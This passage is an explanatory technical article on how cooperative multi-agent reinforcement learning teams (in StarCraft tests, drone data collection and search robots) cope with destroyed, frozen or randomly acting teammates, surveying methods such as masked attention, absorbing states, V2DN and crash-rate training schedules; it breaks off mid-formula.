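# How learned multi-agent teams cope with destroyed, malfunctioning and erratic teammates

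## Learned teams and the assumption that every teammate works

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent may be a drone, a warehouse robot or a single unit in a computer game. Each agent follows a policy, a learned rule that turns its observations into actions. All the agents receive the same reward, so none gains by outdoing a teammate. Training typically takes place in a simulator and can run for millions of steps. The agents then use the finished policies, usually without further learning.

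Most of this training assumes that every team member keeps working. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states that a fundamental assumption of most successful methods is that agents reliably carry out the actions their policies prescribe. This assumption fails when real machines develop hardware or software faults, or when an enemy deliberately disables them in combat.

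### The Dec-POMDP and centralized training

The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from a set of agents, a set of states that the world can be in, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. Three functions tie these together. The transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ gives the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The observation function gives the probability of what the agents observe next. The reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ pays one number to the whole team. The aim is to maximize the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted by a factor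 $\gamma$ per step:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

No agent has access to the state, so agent $i$ must choose its actions using only its history $h_i$, the record of its own observations and actions. This makes finding the best set of policies NEXP-complete, meaning that the computation grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case. Practical methods therefore find approximate solutions.

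Most learned teams use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the learning algorithm has every agent's observations and actions, and often the true state. After deployment, each agent acts only on its own history, so it no longer has the information that would immediately show that a teammate had broken down.

Four ordinary learning methods, or base algorithms, recur in work on failing teammates. VDN and QMIX learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return that follows from taking a given action and acting well afterwards. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced VDN, which approximates the team's Q-value as a plain sum of one value per agent:

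$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The sum is largest when every term is largest, so each agent can pick its own highest-valued action. *QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights depend on the full state and cannot be negative. Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's, and the agents' separate choices still make up the best joint choice. Amato points out that this should fail in tasks where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

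MADDPG and MAPPO train a policy directly, with the help of a critic, a second network that estimates how well things are going. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes MADDPG, in which the critic takes in the actions of all the agents, while each policy takes in only its own agent's observation. The critic is used only during training. MAPPO also uses a central critic, and it limits how far any one update can move the policy. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tests MAPPO at length. In most of its experiments all the agents share one network, so each agent has practised only with copies of itself.

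### The test environments

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, which became the field's most popular test. It uses combat from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learned agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a fixed range, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy army. Scenario names include the number of units. In `5m_vs_6m`, for example, five learned marines fight six scripted ones. An episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

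In SMAC, the win rate is the share of test episodes in which the team kills every enemy unit in time. A win with one survivor counts the same as a win without casualties. The default reward adds up damage dealt, enemy units killed and a bonus for winning, with no term for the team's own losses. Training therefore rewards a policy for keeping teammates alive only indirectly, because live teammates help the team win.

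SMAC also turned out to be too predictable. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues trained policies that received only the agent's identity and the current time step. On some maps these policies did as well as policies with full observations, and there were only four maps on which they failed to learn anything good. Such a team replays a memorized sequence and cannot react to anything, including a failed teammate. A high win rate on those maps is therefore weak evidence that agents respond to one another at all. The successor benchmark, also called SMACv2, draws new unit types and starting positions for every episode but keeps the same win rule.

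In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a small grid and collect food, and success is the amount collected. Every agent and every item of food has a level. Agents can pick up an item only if those next to it choose to collect together and their levels add up to at least the item's level. Mguni and colleagues use a 5×5 grid with four agents and one item. If the item needs the combined level of all four and one agent is idle, the other three can't collect it, whatever policy they learn. If the levels of the other three are enough, they can still collect it. A score from this environment therefore means little without knowing which case applied.

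The particle-world pursuit task, also called SimpleTag or predator-prey, is a chase in continuous space where the prey is faster than the predators, so they have to close in together. In the five-against-three version in *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a collision with a prey counts as a capture and rewards all the predators, and success is the share of test episodes that end well for them. Mguni and colleagues report a capture rate. The prey may be learning too, which makes scores harder to interpret. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) reports that the predators' scores rise as they cooperate better, then fall as the prey learns to dodge. A falling score may therefore be unrelated to teamwork. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) avoids this problem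 by training the prey first and then holding its policy constant, which makes the prey part of the environment and the task purely cooperative.

Traffic Junction is a grid of roads on which agents must pass through intersections without colliding. Mguni and colleagues run it with four to six agents and count an episode as a failure if it contains any collision. This measure is harsh for a team with a faulty member, since one faulty agent can make an episode fail even when every other agent drives well.

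### How reliable partners produce dependence

If a partner always does its half of a job during training, any effort an agent makes to guard against the partner's failure lowers its reward, so the agent learns not to make it. The agent also gets no experience of what happens after a failure. Its policy still outputs an action in that situation, but training has not shaped that action.

The assumption sits in the learning rule as well as in the training data. To update its values, VDN compares the current estimate with a target made of the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next step:

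$$y = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a'_i} Q_i(h'_i, a'_i)$$

Taking the maximum inside the sum values the next step as if every agent will take its best action there, and repeated updates extend this to every later step. QMIX does the same with its mixing network in place of the sum, and MADDPG's target is calculated as if all the agents will keep following their policies. So a high value for advancing on the enemy depends on everyone else advancing competently.

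Lowe and colleagues warned early on that an agent in a competitive game can do well by overfitting to its opponents' behaviour, and that the resulting policy is brittle when the opponents change. The point seems to extend to partners, which are if anything easier to overfit to, because their actions are meant to help.

*Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest small example. Two agents stand on a 10×10 grid with two buttons. The game ends when the agents have touched both buttons or after 20 steps. The team loses a point for each ordinary step and gains 5 for touching a button, so finishing sooner gives a higher score. Each agent observes only its own position. The agents' starting positions and the buttons' locations are the same in every game.

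Agents trained with QMIX solve this by splitting the work, each taking the shortest path to the nearer button. Zhao and colleagues then froze one agent for a whole episode. The other agent, whose observation didn't show that its partner had stopped, walked straight to its own button, touched it, and wandered until time ran out without touching the second button.

The missing information is only part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues also trained agents with the same narrow observation in episodes where a partner sometimes crashed, and the survivor went on to touch the second button. It did not need to detect the crash. In this game, an agent loses nothing by going on to the other button after touching its own, because a healthy partner will end the episode anyway. That is probably also why QMIX never learned to do it. In normal training, an agent's steps after touching its own button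 don't affect the return, so the learned values don't favor one direction over another.

The example is a toy with one fixed layout. In most real tasks, guarding against a teammate's failure will mean giving something up. For example, a drone that covers its neighbour's sector in case the neighbour fails is not covering its own.

### Four kinds of failure

A removed teammate is one that an enemy has destroyed or that has dropped out for good. A frozen teammate is still present but does nothing, and an erratic teammate acts at random. An adversarial teammate takes actions that make the team fail.

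Removed, frozen, erratic and adversarial teammates call for different responses. A removed agent leaves the team with one fewer member but cannot get in anyone's way. A frozen agent can block a corridor, and it still looks like a working partner to an agent that has learned to wait for it. With an erratic agent, the others also have to cope with meaningless movements. An adversarial agent may do harm where the team relies on it most.

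Some papers use one term for different kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues use "crash" for agents that freeze in the button game and for agents that act at random in their StarCraft experiments. Mguni and colleagues use "malfunction" for both random and worst-case actions. Two papers that both report robustness to agent failure may therefore have tested quite different things.

Besides the kind of failure, a test depends on several other choices, the most basic of which is which agent fails. Sunehag and colleagues describe a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns the task and the other learns to keep out of its way. Freezing the lazy agent would barely affect such a team's performance, while freezing the active one would remove nearly all of it. A test that picks the failing agent at random averages these two effects.

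Zhao and colleagues use a crash rate, the probability that a given agent is faulty for a whole episode, and draw faults independently for each agent. At 0.1, the highest rate they test, a team of eight has at least one faulty member in about 57% of episodes and a team of three in about 27%, so many episodes in the "faulty" condition contain no fault. The fault-conditioned win rate that Mguni and colleagues report for SMACv2 counts only episodes in which at least one agent malfunctioned.

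Fault models also differ in timing and duration. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, a crash happens at the start and lasts until the end. In that of Mguni and colleagues, there is some probability at each time step that one agent executes a corrupted action for that step. An agent with a per-step failure probability of 0.01 will malfunction at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes, but it loses only one action per episode on average. If it instead crashed at the start of 63% of episodes, it would lose an average of 63 actions per episode. If a fault lasts until the end, a test can measure only robustness, the performance a team keeps during a disturbance. If the fault ends earlier, the test can also measure resilience, the team's recovery afterwards.

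Finally, how well a team copes depends on whether the survivors can tell that something is wrong, and whether the agents trained on the same faults they will meet in the test. Mguni and colleagues treat a mismatch between training and test faults as the hardest of their three difficulty levels.

### Dead teammates are ordinary in SMAC

In SMAC, enemy fire routinely kills learned units during both training and testing, and the rest fight on. Under the rules Samvelyan and colleagues set, a dead agent can take only an empty action called no-op, which living agents cannot take, and the episode continues as long as each side has a unit left. Yu and colleagues report that on most maps an agent is dead in about 20% of the time steps in a training batch.

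Agents die often enough in battle that the training method had to account for it. When an agent dies, its own observation goes blank, but the critic's input still includes live information about the battle, and the critic predicts poorly from this odd mixture. A remedy called "death masking" replaces that input with zeros plus the dead agent's identity. It clearly outperformed both leaving the input alone and dropping the steps after death. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) also masks inactive agents this way, for tasks where a collision can disable an agent mid-episode, and adds a flag showing whether each agent is active.

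So a SMAC policy has plenty of experience of losing teammates. Every episode starts with the full team, though, and units die from the fighting, so these losses differ from a unit vanishing at full health in the first second. Survivors also get no notice of a death. They observe only living teammates within sight range, and Samvelyan and colleagues state that an agent cannot distinguish a dead teammate from a distant one.

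Living teammates that misbehave are much rarer in the training data than dead ones. SMAC turns off the game's automatic return fire for the learned units, so a frozen unit takes damage without shooting back, which a competent teammate would not do for long. The other units could in principle notice this, because they observe the last actions of allies in view, but they have had little chance to learn what it means.

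Agents in training do routinely see living teammates make stray moves, because agents explore by acting at random some of the time. In the standard SMAC set-up, all of an agent's moves are random at first, and the share falls over the first 50,000 steps to 5%, where it stays. Long runs of random moves are then very rare. The chance that a given agent picks ten moves in a row at random is about one in ten trillion. VDN and QMIX also compute their learning targets as if each agent will take its best action from the next step on, so they treat each stray move as a single mistake.

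## Destroyed teammates and teams that shrink

When a team loses a drone to enemy fire or a dead battery, the remaining members carry on, as teams in SMAC routinely do. Removal causes two technical problems for the learning algorithm. First, most neural networks take a fixed number of input values, so something has to fill the place of the missing agent. Second, an agent that dies early may have done something that wins the mission later, and training has to reinforce that action even though the agent was gone when the reward arrived.

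### Filling an empty slot

A fully connected network multiplies each input by its own learned weight, so it needs the same number of inputs every time. If a network has room for eight drones and only five are left, the program has to fill the three empty slots with some constant. That constant looks like any other measurement, so the network has to learn from examples that it means a drone is missing.

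Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this affects learning in a task with no agents. A network had to compute the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. When there were fewer than ten, zeros filled the remaining places, in shuffled positions. The more places could be empty, the more examples the network needed. Fillers of −1 or 1 were also reasonable choices, but a filler of 0.4 made the task unsolvable because 0.4 could also be one of the real numbers. The task became much easier when every sample had the same number of fillers, so much of the difficulty comes from the changing count, which also occurs in a team that loses members at unpredictable moments.

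### Masks and attention

A validity mask is a list of ones and zeros recording which slots hold real entries. It helps only if the network can leave an entry out of its calculation. Attention, the central mechanism in modern language models, can do this.

An attention layer turns each agent's observation into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares agent $i$'s query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every agent $j$, and the better the match, the more of $j$'s value goes into the result for $i$. With a mask $m_j$ that is 1 for active agents and 0 for removed ones, the weight that $i$ gives to $j$ is

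$$w_{ij} = \frac{m_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l m_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A removed agent has a weight of exactly zero, whatever number happens to sit in its slot, and the other weights still add up to one. Averaging the results over the active agents then gives a vector of the same length for a team of two as for a team of eight. In the averaging task, an attention network that received only the real numbers learned faster than the padded network and was less affected by how much the count varied.

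*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of this remedy on drones. Its method, F-MADDPG, adapts MADDPG to drones that collect data from sensors on the ground. Each drone's policy takes in the relative positions of up to 12 of the nearest uncollected sensors and up to seven of the nearest active drones, with a mask for each list. The critic takes in the observations and actions of all the active drones, and each entry has a learned label that identifies the drone it came from.

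De Souza Lamenza and colleagues compared F-MADDPG with ordinary MADDPG, whose fully connected networks had −1 in every empty slot. Both methods trained on teams of varying size. F-MADDPG took 5.3 million training steps to reach at least 90% success on three checks in a row, and the padded version took 9.8 million. Padding mostly slowed training here, since both methods were close to 100% by the end. F-MADDPG finished missions 7.2 seconds faster on average, but its success rate with a single drone, which is what a team is left with after heavy losses, was 6.5 percentage points lower than the padded version's.

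### Credit for what happens after an agent's death

Cohen and colleagues call the credit problem "posthumous credit assignment". In Dungeon Escape, one of their test games, five agents have to leave a room through a locked door. A dragon carries the key, and the agents can get it only if one of them runs into the dragon, which removes that agent and the dragon from the game. If a teammate then carries the key to the door, the team receives a reward of 1, but the agent that ran into the dragon never receives it because its record ends at the collision.

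PPO, the single-agent method that MAPPO extends, trains each agent only on its own experience. In Dungeon Escape, the PPO agents escaped about half the time, when one of them bumped into the dragon by accident. Their reward fell during training, apparently because each agent was learning to avoid the dragon.

The usual remedy is an absorbing state. When an agent dies, its record continues with a special constant observation until the episode ends for everyone. The agent's actions no longer change its state or affect the world. Because the record includes reward that arrives after the agent's death, ordinary learning can credit that reward to what the agent did before it died. The all-zero observations that SMAC returns for dead units are absorbing states, and death masking is a variant of the same idea.

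Absorbing states are fillers, so they bring back the input problem. They also take up memory and communication: in a team that has lost more than half its members, most of the stored data describes inactive agents. The same constant observation also comes before both victories and defeats, so the critic has to predict widely varying returns from it.

Cohen and colleagues' own method, MA-POCA, does without absorbing states. Its critic applies attention only to the agents that are active at each step. In its simplest, one-step form, the learning target is

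$$y_t = r_t + \gamma V\big(\{o^i_{t+1} : i \text{ active at } t+1\}\big)$$

When an agent dies during step $t$, MA-POCA's critic calculates the value $V$ at the next step from the survivors' observations alone, but $V$ still estimates the whole team's future return. That estimate enters the target for the dead agent's last action, so a useful sacrifice gets credit. To separate the agent's own contribution from everyone else's, MA-POCA subtracts a baseline, a second estimate of the team's return that uses the other agents' actions but not this agent's. The same calculation works if new agents join partway through.

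MA-POCA was compared with COMA, an earlier method with the same sort of baseline, here given a fully connected critic and padded with all-zero absorbing states. Over ten training runs per game, MA-POCA learned much faster and more consistently in Dungeon Escape and in Baton Pass, a game in which agents bring in new teammates by pressing a button. COMA eventually found the best policy in both, much as the padded method used with the drones learned slowly but succeeded. MA-POCA was also slightly faster in two games where no agents die or join, so some of its advantage probably comes from attention in general.

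F-MADDPG also uses attention, but it gives no posthumous credit. If a drone fails during step $t$, its target for that step is just $r_t$, while each survivor's target includes the estimated future value of the smaller team. In principle, this undervalues anything the lost drone had set up for the others. De Souza Lamenza and colleagues found no sign that it mattered in their task. This is unsurprising, because their simulator picks the failing drones at random, so no action changes a drone's chance of failing and no drone has to choose between surviving and helping the team. Cutting off the future with a small fixed probability $p$ per step amounts to discounting later rewards by roughly an extra factor of $1 - p$, which is hardly noticeable when $p$ is 0.002. In combat, flying closer to the enemy can help the team but also get the drone shot down, so the same shortcut would probably train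 drones to be too cautious.

### The F-MADDPG failure tests

In the data-collection task, between one and eight drones have to visit between one and 36 sensors, whose positions they know. The simulator draws new positions for each mission. A drone automatically collects a sensor's data when it comes within 20 metres of it horizontally. The team earns 10 points for each newly collected sensor. On every step without a collection, it loses up to one point, equal to the fraction of sensors not yet collected from. A mission succeeds if the team collects from every sensor within 500 seconds of simulated time. A failed mission's completion time counts as 500 seconds.

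After each step the simulator removes each active drone, for good, with per-step failure probability $p$. It never removes the last one. De Souza Lamenza and colleagues trained one policy with no failures, one with $p = 0.0005$ and one with $p = 0.002$, each for 25 million steps, and tested all three policies at all three rates. These are the success rates:

| Failure probability in training | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.0005 | Tested at 0.002 |
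|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.66% |
| 0.0005 | 99.09% | 99.09% | 98.92% |
| 0.002 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.60% |

Completion times also changed little with the failure rate used in testing. The policy trained without failures averaged 31.22 seconds when nothing failed and 31.16 seconds at the highest failure rate. The policy trained at a failure rate of 0.0005 averaged 36.18 and 37.15 seconds in the same two tests, and the policy trained at 0.002 took about 33 seconds. Training with failures therefore gave no consistent gain, and the policy trained without them did at least as well as the others.

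Another experiment gives a likely reason. De Souza Lamenza and colleagues tested two policies trained without failures, one on teams of varying size and one only on teams of five. They ran both on missions that started with five drones, raising $p$ from 0 to 1. As losses increased, the success rate of the five-drone policy fell sharply, while that of the policy trained on varied teams stayed high throughout.

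### How much the failure tests can show

A success rate near 99% sounds like near-immunity to losses, but the time limit is generous. The same study measured how long teams of each size take when nothing fails:

| Drones at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean completion time (seconds) | 118.8 | 148.9 | 84.5 | 37.9 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 23.6 | 24.6 |

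A single drone needs about 119 seconds on average, nearly five times as long as a team of eight, but still finishes with about 380 seconds left. So a team of eight that lost seven members in the first second would usually count as successful. The success rate also can't reflect total loss, because the simulator always spares one drone. For an operator who needs the data quickly, or whose batteries last two minutes, completion time is more informative.

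The average completion times in the failure test hardly changed, though. They should have risen if many drones had disappeared early in their missions, so it seems that few did. The missions were short, and if a time step lasts one second, a drone on a 31-second mission has only about a 6% chance of being lost at the highest failure rate and about 1.5% at the lower one. Most of the missions in the "failure" columns may therefore have gone almost exactly like those without failures.

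The two sets of times are also inconsistent. The times by team size average about 64 seconds when teams of one to eight are weighted equally, twice the 31 seconds in the failure test for a policy that apparently had the same training. Either the policies or the mix of missions must have differed, so it isn't safe to compare figures between the two tests.

Each condition rests on a single training run, and the reported confidence intervals cover only the variation between test missions. Two training runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different policies. The policy trained at 0.0005 was slower than those trained at both 0 and 0.002, which is probably due to luck rather than failure training. Two drones also took longer than one, and five took longer than four. A few unfinished missions could explain the slower time for two drones, because each one counts as 500 seconds. When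 the researchers let each drone observe only its nearest teammate instead of up to seven, the average for three drones dropped from 84.5 to 47.0 seconds. This policy evidently handles some team sizes badly, and a policy from another run might have trouble with different sizes.

The evidence that failure training brings no gain is therefore weak, because it comes from a comparison of three runs at failure rates that may have removed few drones. The collapse of the five-drone policy is more convincing because the effect was large and an earlier study by the same group also found that policies trained with larger teams did poorly with fewer drones.

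### Why varied team sizes can stand in for failures

In the data-collection task, a team that has just lost a drone is in the same position as a team that started without it. The simulator immediately removes the lost drone from the other drones' observations, and the policy has no memory, so its actions depend only on where the remaining drones and uncollected sensors are. If a five-drone mission loses two drones, it becomes a three-drone mission with some of the work already done, and a policy that can fly three-drone missions needs no extra ability to handle it.

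At the experiment's extreme, $p = 1$, four of the five drones vanish after the first step and the last one flies the rest of the mission alone. The policy trained on varied teams had flown many solo missions in training. F-MADDPG's preferred sampling rule picks each team size with a probability inversely proportional to the size, so about 37% of training missions have a single drone and only about 5% have eight. The rule favors small teams because all the drones share one network, so a step with eight drones yields eight training samples, while a step with one drone yields only one. Compared with picking all sizes equally often, the rule raised the success rate by 3 percentage points on average and by 9.7 points for single drones.

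The five-drone policy failed even though it had the same masks and attention layers. This architecture lets a network accept a shorter list of teammates, but the network learns how to use short lists only by training on them. All the policies in the failure table were F-MADDPG policies, so it remains open whether a padded network trained on the same mix of team sizes would cope with losses equally well.

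The substitution depends on two features of the task. Every survivor learns of a loss immediately and without error, which a real radio link does not guarantee, and the loss does no harm beyond making the team smaller. When drones carry a load together on cables, by contrast, losing one also shifts weight onto the others in mid-flight, and practice with smaller teams never includes that shift.

### Other drone teams that lose members

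Alarcon Granadeno, Chambers and Cleland-Huang (2025) used a similar approach in *Multi-source Plume Tracing via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, training simulated drones to find two sources of an airborne pollutant in a three-dimensional grid. Each drone measures the concentration at its location, with 5 to 10% noise, and shares its readings with the others. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, chooses each drone's next move. An episode succeeds if the team finds both sources in time.

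Success rose from 90.08% with one drone to 99.34% with three and 98.66% with five, over 10,000 test episodes for each team size. The average search shortened from about 75 steps with one drone to about 48 with five. Each team was trained separately and lost no drones, and this version of the paper leaves drone failures to future work. Because a lone drone finds both sources about 90% of the time, losing four of five drones in a failure test might not lower the success rate much, but the search would take up to 57% longer.

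The journal version, also from 2025, adds drone failures. The project's web page, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Plume Tracing*, presents its focus as robustness and recovery when drones develop common faults during a mission. According to de Souza Lamenza and colleagues, the tests include both permanent dropout of drones and communication blackouts, while the training varied the starting team size without deliberately injecting failures. A second recurrent network condenses the readings from any number of teammates into a fixed-length vector, serving the same purpose as masked attention in F-MADDPG. Relying on team-size variation is a little riskier here because a drone that loses a teammate partway through a mission carries a memory of the larger team, which a drone that started in a smaller team doesn't have.

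De Souza Lamenza and colleagues describe two other designs. For a coverage mission, Ramezani and colleagues (2024) kept a separate configuration for each team size, and the survivors switched to the one that matched their new number. This design doesn't need a flexible network, but it requires training and storing every configuration, and the survivors have to know how many of them are left. Tong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to patrol an area and tested them after permanent failures and after new members joined. Their agents mark teammates' positions on a map of fixed size, so the input never changes shape. Tong and colleagues also ran extra training episodes with a single agent, which is similar to what F-MADDPG's sampling rule does.

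*Multi-Drone Cooperative Search with Random Faults*, a 2025/26 student project at the University of Bologna, varies team size and fault rate together during training. Its drones search a 32×32 grid for a hidden target. Any drone can break down permanently, and no central authority announces the loss.

### Planning for losses before they happen

Practice with smaller teams prepares the survivors for the time after a loss. It doesn't change what the full team does beforehand, and sometimes that should change. Guo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *R-FAC*, give a small example with search robots. A target is at place A with probability 0.8 and at place B with probability 0.2. Two robots each choose one place to go to, and each breaks down on the way with probability $\rho$. If they split up, the robot that was sent to the right place has to survive, so they find the target with probability $1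 - \rho$. If both go to A, they find it if the target is there and at least one of them arrives, which has probability $0.8(1 - \rho^2)$. The two plans are equally good when

$$1 - \rho = 0.8(1 - \rho)(1 + \rho), \quad \text{that is,} \quad \rho = 0.25$$

The robots should double up when the failure probability is above 25% and spread out when it is below. A policy trained only on reliable teams of one and two would learn to spread out, and nothing in its training would correct this. The difference is small near the threshold, though. At $\rho = 0.3$, doubling up succeeds 72.8% of the time and spreading out succeeds 70% of the time.

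Guo and colleagues also show that losses cause trouble for VDN's way of adding up values. In a search, one robot at the target is as good as two. Say that finding the target is worth 100 points. Then a pair of robots about to reach it should have a value of 100, and so should either robot alone. No two numbers can each equal 100 and also add up to 100. If each robot has a 30% chance of failing, the compromise with the smallest average squared error gives each robot a value of about 59, so that the team's value is 118 when both work and 59 when one is left. Guo and colleagues replace the sum with

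$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \log \sum_i \exp Q_i$$

where the sum runs over the robots that still work. This behaves like a soft maximum. Two robots worth 100 each give a team value of 100.7, and one alone gives 100. In a similar two-robot example, the resulting method, V2DN, ended training with a squared prediction error about a thousand times smaller than VDN's. As with QMIX, each robot can still choose its own best action. The replacement suits tasks where robots duplicate one another's work. Where their contributions really do add up, as when each drone delivers its own parcel, the plain sum would be the better fit.

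In simulated searches of a museum and an office by three to five robots, V2DN had the shortest expected search times in most settings. The researchers judged five working robots to be enough for either building. With five robots and a 10% chance of failure before the start, V2DN came second to a method that simply spreads the robots out. The other methods tested included planning algorithms and learning methods that ignore failures. These also differ from V2DN in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of V2DN's advantage comes from planning for losses.

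Guo and colleagues also ran the method on four wheeled robots in a mock house with 12 rooms. When no robot could fail, the learned plan spread them out, and they found the target in all 100 trials. When each robot had a 40% chance of failing before the start, a plan trained for such failures sent two robots to the room most likely to hold the target, and detection fell to 76%. All four robots would fail in only about 2.6% of these trials, so in most of the misses, working robots must have failed to reach the target's room in time.

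The drones in the F-MADDPG study had no comparable reason to guard against a teammate's failure. Unlike a moving search target, a sensor stays in place, so if the drone heading for it fails, another can go there later, and the 500-second limit leaves enough time. Whether training with failures helps probably depends on whether the survivors can still make up the lost work.

### Probabilistic agent dropout

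A general theory of planning for losses runs into a counting problem. Each of $N$ agents may or may not survive, so there are $2^N$ possible surviving teams, or 256 for a team of eight. Estimating how well a policy works for every one of them would take a great many trial runs. Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli (2023), in *Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs*, found conditions under which this is unnecessary. In their model, agent $n$ stays in the team with a known probability $\beta_n$, independently of the others. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average value over all the possible surviving teams $W$:

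$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_W\left[V^\pi(x \mid W)\right]$$

They prove that this average equals the value of one ordinary decision process, which they call the robust MDP, so the number of cases to evaluate drops from $2^N$ to one.

A controller can also estimate this value before any teammate drops out, by applying importance sampling to runs of the full team. The team keeps flying with a policy known to be good. To evaluate a different policy, the controller weights each recorded run by how much more or less likely that policy would have been to produce the same actions. The controller can then prepare a plan for a damaged team without making the intact team fly badly to test it.

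The proof needs strong assumptions. A central planner observes the whole state and sends each agent its own instruction, so this is not a Dec-POMDP, and the survivors don't have to work anything out for themselves. After a dropout, the remaining agents must behave as they did on average when the others were present. The reward must also be a sum of separate terms, each depending on one agent's state and instruction alone:

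$$r(x, \boldsymbol{\alpha}) = \sum_n r_n(x_n, \alpha_n)$$

The last condition excludes most of the tasks described above. A sensor that gives a single reward, to the first drone that reaches it, does not meet the condition, and neither does a search in which a second robot at the target adds nothing. Fiscko and colleagues introduce the problem with a drone formation that has to keep equal spacing, and even that seems to need a reward that compares the drones' positions. With separate rewards, losing an agent removes that agent's own term from the team's reward and may also affect how the others move. The harder cases are those in which the value of an agent's work depends on what its teammates are doing.

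## Frozen and randomly acting teammates

Frozen and erratic teammates stay in the team, so the others still observe them and may keep counting on them.

### The Crashed Dec-POMDP

Zhao and colleagues gave this situation a formal model, the Crashed Dec-POMDP. It adds one number to the ordinary Dec-POMDP, the crash rate $\alpha$. At the start of each episode, the simulator independently draws a status for every agent $i$:

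$$c_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\alpha)$$

Each agent's status is 1 (crashed) with probability $\alpha$, and a crashed agent stands still or acts at random for the whole episode. Otherwise its status is 0 (healthy), and it follows its policy. The aim is still to maximize expected return, now averaged over all combinations of healthy and crashed agents.

If the statuses count as part of the hidden state, the model is an ordinary Dec-POMDP, and QMIX can train on it unchanged. The agents' problem is still harder, because the best action may depend on a teammate's status, which they can only infer from what they observe.

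*Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2019) addressed fault tolerance by using attention to help agents draw on correct observations from several teammates at once. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues believed they were the first to study crashes in multi-agent systems. Their study still counts as an early result on teammates that misbehave, because the 2019 paper seems to have dealt more with bad information than with bad actions. Later studies added faults that begin partway through an episode and faults that come and go.

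### What random teammates cost in StarCraft

In the StarCraft experiments, crashed units act at random. Zhao and colleagues trained QMIX without crashes for 2 million steps and tested it at crash rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. They tested each trained model in 128 episodes and averaged the results over five training runs.

Two of the maps are standard. In `3s_vs_5z`, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range. In `3s5z_vs_3s5z`, each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots. Zhao and colleagues designed the other two maps to give the learned team surplus strength, so that a crash would not make the battle much harder. In `8m_vs_5z`, eight Marines face five Zealots, and in `8s_vs_3s5z`, eight Stalkers face three Stalkers and five Zealots.

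The table gives win rates in percent for ordinary QMIX and for QMIX with the study's best training method, the adaptive schedule:

| Map | Training | Crash rate 0.01 | Crash rate 0.05 | Crash rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `3s5z_vs_3s5z` | Ordinary | 85.3 | 64.8 | 43.6 |
| | Adaptive | 88.0 | 67.0 | 51.7 |
| `8m_vs_5z` | Ordinary | 94.1 | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| | Adaptive | 94.2 | 89.4 | 81.1 |
| `8s_vs_3s5z` | Ordinary | 88.6 | 75.8 | 68.6 |
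| | Adaptive | 93.9 | 84.5 | 71.3 |
| `3s_vs_5z` | Ordinary | 67.0 | 61.9 | 56.9 |
| | Adaptive | 88.6 | 83.3 | 79.2 |

On `3s5z_vs_3s5z`, where the teams are evenly matched, ordinary QMIX wins about half as often at the highest crash rate as at the lowest. On `8m_vs_5z`, where its team is stronger than the enemy, it wins about a quarter less often.

### Fixed, rising and adaptive crash rates

Crashes during training let the healthy agents practise with faulty teammates, but too many can stop them from learning the task at all. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a "coach", a program that sets the crash rate for each training episode, and compared three schedules. The fixed schedule uses the same rate throughout. The rising schedule starts without crashes and adds a small amount $\Delta\alpha$ per episode, up to 0.10 in StarCraft. The adaptive schedule responds to how well the team is doing:

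$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \rho\,\big(I(e_t \ge \beta) - \alpha_t\big)$$

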